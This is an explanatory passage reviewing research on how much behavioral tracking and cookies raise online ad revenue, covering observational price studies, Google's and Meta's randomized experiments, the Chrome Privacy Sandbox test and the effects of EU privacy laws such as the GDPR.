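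The estimate for themed sites means that a publisher with a clear subject could lose almost nothing without tracking. The difference between small and large publishers matters because the ad industry often warns that privacy rules will hurt small publishers most. These are averages, though, and some topics don't fit them. Sports and car sites have clear subjects but had some of the largest gaps, at 71% and 70%, while dating sites got 20% more for untracked users. The topic figures are raw price gaps, so differences in devices or ad formats may explain some of them.

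More than 90% of the publishers in the 2016 data earned higher prices from tracked users, but the gap varied widely. Laub and colleagues found a raw gap of 60% when they counted every ad equally and 26% when they counted every publisher equally. A study of one media company could easily find a gap far from the average for an exchange, even if the researchers made no mistakes.

Publishers also have some control over how much they depend on tracking. In the 2016 data, prices were 28% lower without tracking for small ads but only 6% lower for large ones. Advertisers who can't choose the viewer seem willing to pay for an ad that is harder to ignore.

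### How much fees can explain

Another possible explanation is that intermediaries keep most of the premium. Marotta and colleagues mention a press claim that an ad without a third-party cookie sells for 2% of the price of the same ad with one. If advertisers pay far more for tracked users but publishers receive only 4% more, intermediaries must be keeping the difference. The studies do measure different payments. Beales recorded what advertisers paid for space and data together, whereas Marotta and colleagues recorded what the publisher received after the exchange took its share.

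Fees alone can't explain the difference between 4% and 52%. If advertisers spend $100 on ads for tracked users, a 52% drop means they spend $48 on the same number of ads for untracked users. In the Beales survey, networks passed on an average of 54.6% of their display revenue to publishers, so the publisher would get about $55 for the tracked ads. To lose only 4%, it would need more than $52 for the untracked ads, but it could get at most $48 even if intermediaries charged no fees.

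A smaller effect is plausible. The surveyed networks spent 8.9% of their revenue on data. If untracked users involved no data cost and everyone split the rest in the usual proportions, a 52% fall in advertisers' spending would reduce the publisher's revenue by about 47%. Even this may overstate the effect of fees, since Johnson found that publishers and intermediaries lost about the same proportion at the exchange he studied.

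### Objections to the 4% figure

The 4% figure drew quick criticism from the ad industry, which had long argued that behavioral advertising pays for free content. Paul Bannister, an executive at the digital media company CafeMedia, set out the main objections in an AdExchanger column (Bannister, in *Does Behavioral Targeting Make Publishers More Money?*). His most serious objection was that the researchers had probably measured the wrong cookies. Because a publisher can't easily see whether a visitor's browser has an outside company's cookie, Bannister assumed the data recorded the publisher's own first-party cookies. Those would show only whether someone had visited the site before, so it would be unsurprising to find little effect.

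This objection is probably wrong. Marotta and colleagues describe cookies set by the ad exchange, and records without a cookie ID contained no information about the user's interests. The cookieless ads were also concentrated in Safari, which fits third-party cookies and would be unlikely if the records had tracked first-party cookies.

Bannister was right that one company's sales in one week are a narrow basis for policy, and Marotta and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to other websites. Bannister also objected that the data predated Europe's main privacy law, Safari's stricter tracking rules and the move to auctions in which winners pay their own bid. But Kircher and colleagues date the comparison by Johnson, Shriver and Du to around 2016 as well. The data's age is a reason to doubt that either result describes today's market, but it doesn't explain why they differ.

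Unsold ad slots are a harder problem. Bannister asked how the researchers had counted them, and the analysis by Marotta and colleagues covers completed sales. Suppose a publisher sells 95% of its slots for tracked users at a CPM of $1.00, but only 80% of those for untracked users, at $0.92. The price gap is 8%, but the publisher earns about 23% less from each untracked slot it offers. Data on completed sales would show only the 8% gap.

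Johnson's response was milder than the industry's. He told AdExchanger that publishers vary in how much they rely on behavioral targeting, and that researchers shouldn't be held responsible for how campaigners use their work. He objected to people who cite a single study and ignore the others. For example, his slides list a study by Beales and Eisenach (2014), who found prices more than 66% lower without a cookie after adjusting for the user's device and browser and the ad's size and position. But he calls it an industry study that lacks attention to detail.

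### Recognizing a user and knowing their history

An advertiser can recognize a user without knowing which sites that person has visited. Laub and colleagues used their 2016 data to estimate how much the user ID and the browsing history each add to the price of an ad.

Researchers predicted the price of each ad shown to a tracked user under different assumptions about what advertisers knew. With no tracking data, the average predicted price per thousand ads (CPM) was 53.6 cents. Adding the user ID, which lets advertisers recognize the person, raised it by about 20 cents, to 73.7 cents. Adding the person's browsing history as well raised it by only another 0.2 cents, to 73.9 cents.

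Laub and colleagues think the ID is valuable mainly because it allows measurement. It lets any advertiser link ads to sales and limit how often someone sees the same ad. A history of visits to car sites, by contrast, interests only a few advertisers and makes the person less attractive to the rest. In the data, visits to shopping and technology sites were associated with higher ad prices, and visits to dating, health and car sites with lower ones. The average gain from browsing history was nearly zero because these effects largely canceled out and because a history raised prices substantially for only about 2% of users.

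The result is weaker than it appears because browsing history was measured crudely, by counting a person's visits to 13 kinds of site within one exchange. An advertiser that recognizes the ID can look up much better information in its own records, such as the boots someone left in a shopping basket. Some of the value that Laub and colleagues attribute to recognition may therefore come from histories that other companies hold.

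Evidence suggests that retargeting accounts for a large part of the price difference between ads with and without tracking. Fang and Kawaguchi (2025), in *Estimating the Value of Retargeting in the Online Advertising Market*, studied bids from a platform that buys ads for advertisers. In Google's Chrome browser, its bids were more than 60% lower for ads that weren't retargeted than for ads that were. In their simulations, a complete ban on retargeting lowered the average bid by 30% on Android phones and 50% on Windows computers. The amount publishers receive may change much less than these bids if only one shop wants to retarget each person.

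Retargeting needs a way to recognize the person and one useful fact about them, but it doesn't need a long record of what they read. Similarly, Marotta and colleagues reported in their early results that a cookie with some information attached was worth much more to the publisher than one with very little, but that beyond a certain point, extra information added no value.

This distinction matters for AI assistants because a company whose users log in can already recognize them. If the same pattern holds for assistants, linking those users to advertisers' records of visits and sales could be worth more than storing longer histories. But the histories in these studies were lists of websites, and a record of what someone told an assistant might be much more revealing.

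### What sales records can't settle

Laub and colleagues use their price gap to make a rough estimate of how much ad revenue would be lost if nobody could be tracked. They multiply the gap by the share of ads with tracking to get an average fall of 11% to 16%. Applied to projected worldwide digital ad spending of $585 billion in 2023, that gives a loss of $64 billion to $94 billion. They say this assumes that the market otherwise stays as it is, and today's price gaps can't show how it would change without tracking. The total also includes search and social media ads, which their data don't cover and which rely much more on what a platform learns from its own users.

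Untracked users were also a minority in most of the data: 0.23% of American ad showings in the AdChoices study, 9% at the media company and 15% at the European exchange in 2016. Advertisers have little reason to design campaigns for so few people, but they might try harder to reach them if they were most of their customers.

People without tracking may still differ from other people in ways the records don't capture. Laub and colleagues argue that this shouldn't bias their results much, because advertisers can bid only on what they see, and the exchange assured the researchers that they had the same information as the advertisers. Marotta and colleagues make a similar argument. They also found that Americans without cookies lived in slightly richer areas, but accounting for this didn't change their results.

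Advertisers can see when tracking is missing. If they believe that people who opt out tend to ignore ads, they will bid less for anyone who has opted out. The lower price would then reflect the kind of person who opts out rather than the value of the missing data. This is a bigger concern for the AdChoices study, whose users chose to opt out, than for data in which most people were untracked because they used Safari. Researchers can avoid the problem by switching tracking off for people chosen at random, as Ravichandran and Korula did at Google.

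## Randomized experiments that switch tracking off

Only a company that controls a browser, an ad auction or an ad platform can switch tracking off at random on a large scale. In practice, those companies have been Google and Meta, which both have a financial interest in the results.

### Google's 2019 test and the 70% estimate

For 96 days between May and August 2019, Google withheld personal data from its ad auctions for a small, randomly chosen fraction of visitors to sites that sold ads through Google Ad Manager, its main selling tool for publishers. These visitors saw only ads that didn't depend on a record of their behavior. Ravichandran and Korula reported an average revenue loss of 52%, but losses varied widely among the 500 publishers. Most earned at least 50% less from the affected visitors, and some earned over 75% less, while a handful lost under 10%. The median loss was 64%,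 so the biggest earners presumably lost less than the rest. News sites lost 62% on average, which fits the finding by Laub and colleagues that publishers that cover many topics depend more on tracking than those with a single theme.

The affected visitors also clicked to close ads 21% more often and gave "Seen this ad multiple times" as the reason 29% more often, presumably because, without an ID, advertisers couldn't limit how often a visitor saw the same ad.

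Google switched off cookies only for its own systems. Johnson points out that other companies' buying tools kept using theirs, so some bidders may still have recognized the visitors. The loss might have been larger if no bidder had recognized them.

*Opening the Black Box* (Thornton, Jenkins and colleagues, 2020) describes how economists at the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) studied the value of cookies using data the agency can compel companies to hand over. They reanalyzed Google's experiment for British users and put the loss at up to 70%. Johnson's slides list two changes behind the higher figure. The economists excluded people whose browsers already had no third-party cookies, such as Safari and Firefox users, because the experiment changed nothing for them and including them dilutes the effect. They also counted unsold ad slots as earning zero, which probably overstates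 the loss because publishers can fill some of those slots in other ways. Johnson treats 70% as an upper bound.

### How the Chrome experiment worked

The CMA worried that Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome would hurt Google's competitors in advertising. In 2022, Google promised the CMA it would test how well its replacement tools, the Privacy Sandbox, worked for publishers and advertisers. The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) describes the resulting experiment, which ran in the first half of 2024 and was open to any company.

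Three of the tools mattered most. Protected Audience moved retargeting into the browser. A shop could ask the browser to remember that a visitor had wanted boots. When that person later opened a newspaper's website, the browser ran an auction and picked an ad without revealing the person's interests to anyone. With Topics, the browser used the sites people had recently visited to sort them into categories such as cats or hockey, and passed up to three of these to advertisers. Attribution Reporting told advertisers how many sales followed their ads, but deliberately added errors so that nobody could identify an individual buyer.

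Google randomly assigned browsers to three main groups:

| Group | Third-party cookies | Google's tools | Share of Chrome traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Yes | No | 1% |
| Replacement tools | No | Yes | 0.75% |
| No cookies | No | No | 0.25% |

Another 7.5% of traffic kept its cookies but was labeled so that testers would bid as if the cookies were gone. Companies outside the experiment still used those cookies, which gave them an advantage when bidding against testers. The testers' results from this traffic may therefore exaggerate the damage, and the CMA gave more weight to the groups in which Chrome actually blocked cookies.

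### What publishers lost

*Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* (Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, 2025) provides the most detailed independent results. The three Boston University researchers worked with Raptive, which manages advertising for more than 5,000 websites, and analyzed over 200 million ad showings. An ad exchange has data only on the ads it sells, and losing cookies can change which ads those are. Raptive has data on what the publisher earned from each ad, regardless of who sold it, which makes the experimental groups easier to compare.

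Their 2025 working paper reports that removing cookies cut publishers' revenue by 29.1%. When the study appeared in the journal *PNAS* in May 2026, Boston University announced a fall of about 35%. The two figures differ because they cover different sets of ads. Stronach writes in *Google's Sandbox won't save publisher profits* that the paper gives 29.1% for all ads and 35.3% for ads that had third-party cookies. Even in the status quo group, some ads had no cookie, often because the visitor had refused consent.

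The two figures are consistent if ads with cookies brought in about $82 of every $100 that publishers earned in the status quo group. Removing the cookies cuts that $82 by 35.3%, or $29, and doesn't affect the other $18. The 35% is therefore the better measure of what a cookie adds to an ad, while the 29% is the drop in these publishers' total revenue from Chrome users.

The loss was much larger in Europe. Kobayashi told Seufert in an interview, *Quantifying the advertising value of cookies*, that ads with cookies lost 66% of their revenue in the EU and 33% in the US when the cookies were removed. Those losses equal targeting premiums of 194% and 49%. A smaller share of ads had cookies in the EU (57%) than in the US (81%).

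Kobayashi attributes both differences to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires consent for cookies and may require it for their substitutes. When an American's cookie disappears, an advertiser can often still recognize the person from a scrambled version of their email address, or make a statistical guess from their device. These substitutes are less common in Europe, so the worldwide 35% measures what a cookie adds on top of them, while the European 66% is probably closer to the value of recognizing someone at all. But where people live was not randomized, so other differences between the two markets could explain part of the gap.

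Johnson reads the history similarly. The AdChoices data and Google's first test, which both gave 52%, come from a time when publishers had done less to replace cookies. He told Seufert that when the industry loses one identifier, it tends to develop others instead of moving to contextual advertising. If he is right, a law banning every form of tracking would cost publishers more than 35% at current prices.

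### Why the replacement tools recovered so little

With Google's tools switched on, revenue fell by 27.9% instead of 29.1%, so the tools recovered only about 4% of the loss. They recovered 23% in the EU and 2.4% in the US. Johnson told AdExchanger, in *No Shade, But Does Anyone Still Care About The Privacy Sandbox?*, that advertisers have more reason to adopt such tools where they can't otherwise target 43% of users.

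Running auctions inside the browser also meant that ads took about two seconds to appear instead of one, and some people left the page before the ads loaded. A record of ads shown doesn't include those missing ads, so Gu and colleagues inferred them from the sizes of the groups. For example, the group with the tools was three times as large as the group with neither cookies nor tools, so it should have seen three times as many ads, but it saw about 3% fewer than that.

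That small gap greatly changed the result. Johnson's slides, *The Economics of PEAT*, use early data in which each ad earned 100 units with cookies, 71.76 without them, and 74.86 with Google's tools. The tools seem to recover 3.1 of the 28.24 units lost, or 11%. But if 3.1% of ads never appear and earn nothing, the average with the tools falls to 72.54, and the share recovered falls to 2.8%.

The result doesn't prove that private forms of targeting can't work. Few companies had adopted the tools, and advertisers had little reason to build campaigns around 0.75% of Chrome users. In October 2025, before a larger market could develop, Google announced that it would retire most of the tools. According to *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026), 75% of websites still use ordinary third-party cookies.

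### What other companies found

The CMA received reports from Google and 24 other businesses. Ten testers provided comparable figures for publishers' revenue per ad shown. The median fall was 30%, with a range of about 20% to 50%. These losses occurred with Google's tools in place, so the right comparison is the 27.9% from Gu and colleagues, whose results the CMA also used.

Three testers reported total revenue, which fell much further, by 43%, 58% and 74%. Total revenue depends on both the price of each ad and the number of ads shown, so if each ad earns 30% less and 34% fewer ads appear, revenue falls by 54%. Four testers saw the number of ads fall, by between 3% and 52%. But some publishers and intermediaries hadn't connected their ad slots to the new tools, and more of them would have done so if Google had really removed cookies. The falls in total revenue are therefore probably larger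 than removing cookies would have caused.

Google's own results need some care because two sets of figures are in circulation. In its announcement for publishers, Google (2024) gives losses with the tools of 20% on Ad Manager and 18% on AdSense, its other service for publishers. The CMA also quotes falls of 27% and 15% from a longer Google paper. The first pair is for total revenue and the second is for revenue per ad shown. The number of ads accounts for the difference:

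| Change with the tools but no cookies | Ad Manager | AdSense |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per ad shown | −27% | −15% |
| Number of ads shown | +8% | −4% |
| Total revenue | −21% | −18% |

On Ad Manager, for example, 73% of the old price multiplied by 108% of the old number of ads gives 79% of the old revenue. That is a 21% fall, and the difference from the reported 20% looks like rounding. Google's systems may have shown more ads because few of its rivals were ready to bid with the new tools. If so, Ad Manager took some of its extra sales from other sellers, and publishers who used both Ad Manager and those sellers lost more than Google's total suggests.

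Google found that, without the tools, total revenue fell 34% on Ad Manager and 21% on AdSense. It cites the 34% loss, compared with 52% in its 2019 test, as a sign of progress. Publishers had found more substitutes by 2024, but Google also removed less data in the later test. It left publishers' own data and identifiers in place, whereas in 2019 it withheld all personal data from the auction.

Criteo, an ad company best known for retargeting, put the loss to publishers at 60%. Retargeting depends more than other advertising on recognizing people, so a firm that specializes in it should see a larger fall. Its figure also includes ad slots where Google's tools weren't working yet, and the CMA calculates that spending was 18% higher on the slots where they were. A publisher wouldn't lose 60% of its total revenue unless the rest of its advertisers behaved like Criteo's.

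### Clicks and sales without retargeting

The same three Boston University researchers also studied how the experiment affected advertisers, using data from a platform that ran retargeting campaigns for more than 2,000 of them. Johnson reports that without cookies, clicks on the platform's ads fell by 88%, and purchases and other conversions that followed a click fell by 89%. But the advertisers' total conversions from all sources fell by only about 4.4%.

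The figures differ so much because a tracked ad can get credit for a sale that would have happened anyway. Many people who abandon a pair of boots come back for them without seeing an ad, or find the shop again through a search engine. The 4.4% also averages the effect over everyone who visited the advertisers' sites, including many people the platform would never have targeted. An increase of almost 5% in all conversions could still be well worth paying for, although the estimate is imprecise.

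Advertisers often base their bids on the conversions their software can detect. If the software credits ads with too many sales and advertisers accept its figures, tracking may raise the price of an ad above what it is worth to them. If publishers' revenue falls when tracking is switched off, they lose real money, but the fall doesn't necessarily measure how much better the tracked ads worked.

### Search and YouTube

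Google also tested a much narrower change on its own services, Search and YouTube, where it replaced cookies with Attribution Reporting for measuring conversions. It could still use its first-party data on what people had searched for and watched. Google trained separate bidding software on each group's data, because software trained on fewer recorded sales may bid less for the same ad.

The CMA published the results only as ranges. Search lost 0–10% of its revenue and YouTube lost 10–20%. For ads that relied on cookies to measure most of their conversions, the losses were 10–20% on Search and 30–40% on YouTube. YouTube lost more mainly because it depended more on cookies for measurement. Under the new system, the count of conversions was off by more than 20% for 15% of search campaigns and 25% of YouTube campaigns. In two of Google's tools for ads on other companies' sites, the comparable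 shares were 56% and 66%, counting only conversions that followed a click.

Google's test shows that Search can measure sales somewhat less accurately without losing much money. It didn't measure how much Google earns from keeping a person's search history, because Google kept the history throughout. The loss might also have been larger with no replacement for cookies, and Google tested only certain types of automated campaign. So although Search is the existing business most like an AI assistant that shows ads in response to a request, its small loss doesn't show that assistants have little to gain from tracking.

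### What Meta's offsite data adds

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the finding about long-term customers in the Becker Friedman Institute's brief. The experiment covered more than 70,000 advertisers who normally had Meta show their ads to people likely to buy. For some users, Meta instead chose people likely to click, whom it can identify without offsite data. The researchers then compared people who could see the ads with people who couldn't, to count only the customers the ads had added.

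Without offsite data, the median cost of an added customer rose 31%, from $38.16 to $49.93. At those costs, $1,000 brings in about 26 added customers with offsite data and 20 without it.

This cost falls on advertisers, and Meta's loss depends on how they respond. Ads without offsite data would have to be 24% cheaper to bring in customers at the old cost. If advertisers insisted on that discount and nothing else changed, Meta would lose 24% of its revenue. But an advertiser that makes $80 from each new customer would still pay $50, and Meta might lose little of its business. An advertiser that makes $45 would stop buying, and Meta would lose all of that advertiser's business. The 24% is a useful benchmark, but the experiment didn't measure which kind of advertiser is more common.

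Clicks are also a crude guide to who will buy. If Meta permanently lost offsite data, it would presumably look for better signals in its own records, such as which products people save or discuss, and that could close some of the gap. Johnson's earlier slides cite a 2020 Facebook experiment that tested a more drastic change, removing all personalization. Publishers lost more than 50% of their revenue when Facebook stopped personalizing ads in its Audience Network, through which it sells ads in other companies' apps. That test covered only ads for installing apps, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a platform's own data is worth a good deal even without offsite data.

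### How far the results apply outside the experiments

Nearly everyone who produced these figures had an interest in them. In 2019, when Google depended on third-party cookies that rival browsers were blocking, it published a large estimate of their value. By 2024 it was promoting a replacement, and its estimates of publishers' losses were at or below the low end of the range that other testers reported. Raptive, which supplied the data for the *PNAS* study, earns its money from advertising, and its chief revenue officer, Paul Bannister, had attacked the 4% estimate. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation funded that study. Wernerfelt and colleagues needed Meta's cooperation to run their experiment.

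These ties are less worrying here than in a comparison of past sales, where researchers have to choose what to adjust for. Google assigned Chrome browsers to groups at random, and the CMA was broadly satisfied with the checks on that assignment. But companies decided whether to take part and which results to submit, and the CMA thinks advertisers especially worried about losing cookies were probably more likely to join.

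Some of the biases made the losses look too small. Software that bid on users without cookies had often learned from users with them, an advantage it would soon lose if cookies disappeared everywhere. Some sellers put identifiers back into the auction after Chrome had removed the cookie, a practice known as ID bridging. And some buyers spent the same amount on each group so that they could compare results fairly, which hid part of the fall in publishers' revenue.

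The short duration has the opposite effect, because the experiments capture little of how companies would adjust to a permanent change. One publisher in the Chrome experiment added alternative identifiers, and its revenue improved by a median of 9 percentage points across the places where it tested them. Apple's changes have lasted for years, so they offer better evidence on how far revenue recovers.

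The hardest problem is that advertisers can move their money to users who are still tracked, so a test on 1% of Chrome users may overstate what publishers would lose if every browser blocked cookies. Johnson accepts part of this argument but points out that many advertisers don't have a fixed budget and spend only as long as they can see that their ads are paying off, so publishers would still lose some of the money, perhaps to Search or Facebook. No experiment on a small share of users can show how much they would keep, however carefully the researchers choose the groups.

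## Natural experiments from privacy law

A privacy law affects every website in a country at once and stays in force for years, so advertisers have far more reason to adapt to it than to an experiment on 1% of Chrome users. But its effect on tracking depends on whether websites obey it and whether users consent to being tracked. Studies of privacy laws therefore measure the effect of stopping some tracking for some people, and it is often hard to tell how much tracking stopped.

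### Europe's first rules on tracking

The EU adopted its ePrivacy Directive in 2002, and countries including France, Germany and the UK put it into national law in late 2003 and 2004. Websites had to tell visitors about cookies and web bugs, which are invisible one-pixel pieces of code that report what someone does on a page. Lawyers disagreed about whether websites also needed consent in advance.

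*Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011) compares how well ads worked before and after these laws. The data came from a market research firm that had tested 9,596 ad campaigns between 2001 and 2008. For each campaign, the firm randomly showed the ad to about half of a group of people in the target audience and showed the rest a placebo ad, usually for a charity. It then asked everyone how likely they were to buy the product. The difference between the two groups' answers measures the ad's effect.

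| Campaigns and viewers | Before the laws | After the laws |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns in the EU | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Campaigns elsewhere | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Europeans on non-EU websites | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Non-Europeans on EU websites | 3.2 | −0.6 |

*Percentage points that seeing an ad added to the share of people likely to buy.*

The last two rows suggest that the cause was something about the websites, and the new laws are the obvious candidate. Ads kept working on Europeans who visited American and other foreign sites, but stopped working on foreigners who visited European ones. If Europeans had simply grown tired of online ads, the ads should have stopped working on them everywhere.

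After adjusting for differences between campaigns, Goldfarb and Tucker estimate that the effect of an ad in the EU fell by 1.71 points after the laws, from 2.63 to 0.92, a drop of 65%. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 3.1 points, so the loss could be a small part of the effect or all of it. Fewer than 900 of the campaigns ran in the EU, and only about a fifth of all the survey answers date from before the laws.

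The differences between websites are more convincing than the average. On sites with general content, such as news, the ads lost all their effect. On sites about a particular subject, such as travel or parenting, the estimated loss was much smaller and might have been zero. Laub and colleagues later found the same contrast in ad prices.

The 65% figure is based on what people said they would buy, so it isn't an estimate of lost revenue. Goldfarb and Tucker work out what it might mean for the $8 billion then spent each year on display ads in the US. If advertisers cut spending in proportion to the ads' lost effectiveness, it would fall to $2.8 billion. If they wanted to persuade as many people as before, they would need to buy 2.85 times as many ads, and spending would rise. Goldfarb and Tucker call these worst cases, and they observed neither.

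### What the GDPR requires and what websites did

The GDPR, which the EU passed in 2016 and began enforcing on 25 May 2018, replaced much of this uncertainty with a stricter standard. It treats online identifiers such as cookie numbers as personal data, and a company needs a legal basis to use them. For tracking, regulators generally expect that basis to be consent (Johnson, 2023, *Economic research on privacy regulation*).

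Consent requires a clear act, such as ticking a box, and a pre-ticked box doesn't count. The website must explain each purpose and name every outside company that will receive the data. People must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and a company shouldn't make a service conditional on consent to data use the service doesn't need. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

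Many websites did much less than this. Most companies in one survey said they weren't ready when enforcement began. Dubé and colleagues cite a count from August 2018 in which 57.4% of EU websites used designs that nudged visitors toward agreeing. Regulators complained that sites loaded cookies before asking for consent, but according to Johnson they didn't fine the industry until the end of 2020. Websites dropped some of their outside tracking companies in May 2018, but within months they were using as many as before.

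Money may explain part of this. Johnson points out that obeying the law strictly could cost some websites more than the largest possible fine. For a big publisher that depends on advertising, a one-time fine of 4% of revenue costs less than losing half its ad income every year.

A small measured effect of the GDPR can therefore mean that tracking is worth little or that most of it continued. Some American companies also applied the European rules to all their customers, so comparing European with American users would miss part of the law's effect. There is some evidence that enforcement matters. *Balancing act*, a policy brief from SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, reports that the GDPR reduced traffic less in countries whose regulators had a reputation for leniency.

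### Fewer users who were easier to follow

A law that lets people refuse tracking can make the remaining data better. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2022) uses records from a company that places ads for competing travel agencies on travel websites. It compares sites in five large EU countries with sites in the US, Canada and Russia from April to July 2018. When someone refused consent, the company received no data about that person and showed them no ads.

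The company saw about 12.5% fewer cookies after the GDPR took effect, but those that remained were easier to track. Before the law, about 6% of the cookies seen in a given week on European sites appeared again four weeks later, and the law raised that share by about 8%, or half a percentage point.

Aridor and colleagues think this happened mainly because, before the GDPR, some people protected their privacy by deleting or blocking cookies. Each time such a person came back, the company recorded a new visitor who was never seen again. Under the GDPR, the same person could refuse tracking and leave no record.

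When people refuse tracking instead of deleting their cookies, advertisers can end up paying more for the same remaining customers. Suppose 100 people click on an ad and 10 of them buy a ticket. If 20 of the 100 delete their cookies, and two of those 20 are buyers, the advertiser can link only eight sales to the 100 clicks, so 8% of clicks appear to lead to a sale. If those 20 people instead refuse tracking and never see the ad, the advertiser gets eight sales from 80 clicks, or 10%. Each click then looks 25% more valuable, even though the remaining customers are no more likely to buy than before.

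Clicks on the travel company's ads fell by 13.5%, while advertisers' average bid rose by about 12%. Together, these changes suggest that revenue fell by only 3%. The direct estimate is a fall of roughly 16%, but its margin of error runs from a loss of about a third to a small gain, so the study can't establish whether better records made up for most of the lost users.

Bids might also have risen because fewer people were left to show ads to. Aridor and colleagues think this is less likely, since a shortage would have pushed prices up at once, and the bids rose gradually over several weeks. They admit their evidence on the cause isn't conclusive.

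These advertisers bid on searches, such as a flight from New York to Los Angeles on a certain date, without knowing anything about the person's history. Their ads were contextual, yet they apparently bid more when they could see which clicks led to sales. This fits Laub and colleagues' finding that recognizing a user is worth much more than knowing the user's history. It also suggests that a business with excellent context, like a search engine, can still profit from tracking what people do after they click.

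### Lost sales and lost records

The GDPR also made it harder for researchers to measure its effects. A fall in a shop's recorded sales may mean that it sold less, or that it sold the same amount but more customers refused to let it record their visits.

In *Regulating Privacy Online* (2024), Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver tried to separate the two. They studied 1,084 firms using data from Adobe, whose software measures traffic and sales on other companies' websites. After the GDPR, recorded page views and recorded revenue from EU users both fell by about 12%.

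The visits that remained in the data had more pages and more revenue per visit, which suggests that some less active visitors had dropped out of the records. Goldberg and colleagues used this change to estimate that between 0.6% and 11.7% of users refused consent. They put the real loss of revenue at 0.4% or more, according to SIEPR's brief.

The range is wide because recorded sales can fall when customers refuse tracking, when they buy less, or both. For example, a shop's recorded weekly sales might fall from €100,000 to €88,000. If 11.7% of its customers refused tracking and they spent as much as everyone else, its real sales would have fallen by only about 0.3%. If only 0.6% refused, real sales would have fallen by more than 11%.

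Much of this money comes from goods that websites sell, so the study gives little direct evidence of what publishers earn from ads. But the real losses came disproportionately from visitors who arrived through display ads and marketing emails, the two channels that depend most on personal data. If ads bring in fewer buyers, advertisers will eventually pay less for them. The 0.4% is a lower bound and leaves out any effect of ads that builds up over time.

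### What one publisher's ads earned

The most direct evidence on ad prices comes from Wang, Jiang and Yang, who studied a large American publisher with readers around the world. They compared EU and non-EU users in the five weeks before and after the publisher began to comply with GDPR. The data covered 3.7 billion ad impressions, and advertisers paid this publisher only when someone clicked. Fortin (2025) summarizes the study and interviews Wang in *How GDPR Changed the Game for Display Advertising*.

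For EU users, revenue per click fell by 5.7% and the share of people who clicked fell by 2.1%. This implies that the publisher earned about 7.7% less from each ad it showed, which is the figure comparable to the price gaps in other studies. Purchases and other conversions per click fell by 5.4%, almost as much as the price advertisers paid per click, so advertisers' cost per conversion hardly changed and the publisher bore nearly all of the loss.

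Matching an ad to the subject of the page, such as running a sports ad beside a sports story, offset about 42% of the loss in revenue per click. Ads for travel and financial services were hurt more than ads for shops and household goods, presumably because fewer people are looking for a flight or a mortgage at any given time, and they are harder to find without data.

The 7.7% loss may well be compatible with the much larger 66% loss for European ads with cookies in the Chrome experiment. The experiment removed cookies from every user in a group, while the GDPR removed them mainly from people who refused. If 12% of a publisher's European readers became untrackable and each brought in 66% less, its average revenue per ad would fall by about 8%. The 12% is only an illustration for this publisher, but it is close to the share of cookies that the travel company lost.

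Some of the loss may also have come from the publisher complying early. It adopted the rules on 18 April 2018, and the five weeks that followed ended just before enforcement began for everyone else. During that time, advertisers who disliked the change could spend their money on European websites that hadn't yet complied. Wang told Fortin that five weeks is too short for most publishers to find new ways of selling ads. Wang also rejected the idea that the industry overrates personal data, saying that such data has greatly improved the efficiency and revenue of online advertising.

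### Whether news sites published less

*Does privacy regulation harm content providers?* (Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues, 2026) followed news and media websites in the EU and the US over a long period to see whether privacy rules led publishers to close or publish less. It found no evidence that EU sites were less likely to survive, or that more of them changed how they made money, for example by charging readers. EU sites cut back on some data collection but kept producing content and attracting readers about as well as US sites. A 2022 version of the study reported a small drop in page views per visitor toward the end of the period, with no significant effect on the amount of new content.

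This is good evidence that the GDPR, as websites applied it, didn't cause the collapse that parts of the ad industry had predicted, but it is much weaker evidence about the targeting premium. A newspaper that loses 5% of its ad revenue may accept a lower profit or cut its sales staff before it publishes fewer articles, and many news sites also have subscribers. American sites that adopted European rules would also make the two groups look more alike.

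Drawing on long studies like this one, Moradi and colleagues argue that the industry's warnings rest mostly on short-term losses to particular companies, and that online businesses adapt and keep thriving. Dubé and colleagues worry more about small firms, which find compliance harder to afford. SIEPR's brief partly supports that concern. Large websites were better at getting consent, and Google's share of the market for outside web services rose from 28.8% to 31.9% right after the GDPR, while Facebook's rose from 3.4% to 3.6%. The market as a whole became more concentrated, but that effect had faded by the end of 2018.

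A company that people know and use every day seems to get permission more easily than a tracking firm they have never heard of. Privacy laws based on consent may therefore give companies more reason to collect data directly and less reason to buy it from others.

### Two companies that changed their ads

Campaigners against tracking often cite NPO, the Dutch public broadcaster. In January 2020 its ad sales house, Ster, stopped using tracking cookies and sold ads by context alone. NPO then reported that its digital ad revenue was 62% higher in January and 79% higher in February than in the same months of 2019.

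These figures show that a publisher can drop tracking and still increase its revenue, but not that dropping tracking caused the increase. There was no comparison group, and Ster moved at the same time from outside ad exchanges to its own system for selling contextual ads, which let it keep money that had gone to intermediaries. Most of NPO's visitors had already been refusing tracking, so it had less to lose than a typical website. NPO also offers well-known programs and video, and advertisers may pay well for these regardless of who is watching.

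Meta's experience in Europe should eventually be more informative, because nearly all of its revenue comes from ads that depend on personal data. In November 2023 it let Europeans choose between accepting personalized ads on Facebook and Instagram and paying a monthly fee to see no ads. A year later it cut the fee and added a third option, "less personalized ads," which are chosen mainly from what a person views during that visit, along with details such as age, gender and location. Some of these ads fill the screen for a few seconds and can't be skipped.

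In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million after deciding that the original choice between paying and consenting broke EU competition rules for large platforms. That month Meta warned investors that further changes could significantly hurt its European revenue as early as the third quarter of 2025. In October it gave a similar warning about the fourth quarter. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would offer Europeans a clearer choice between full and limited personalization from January 2026.

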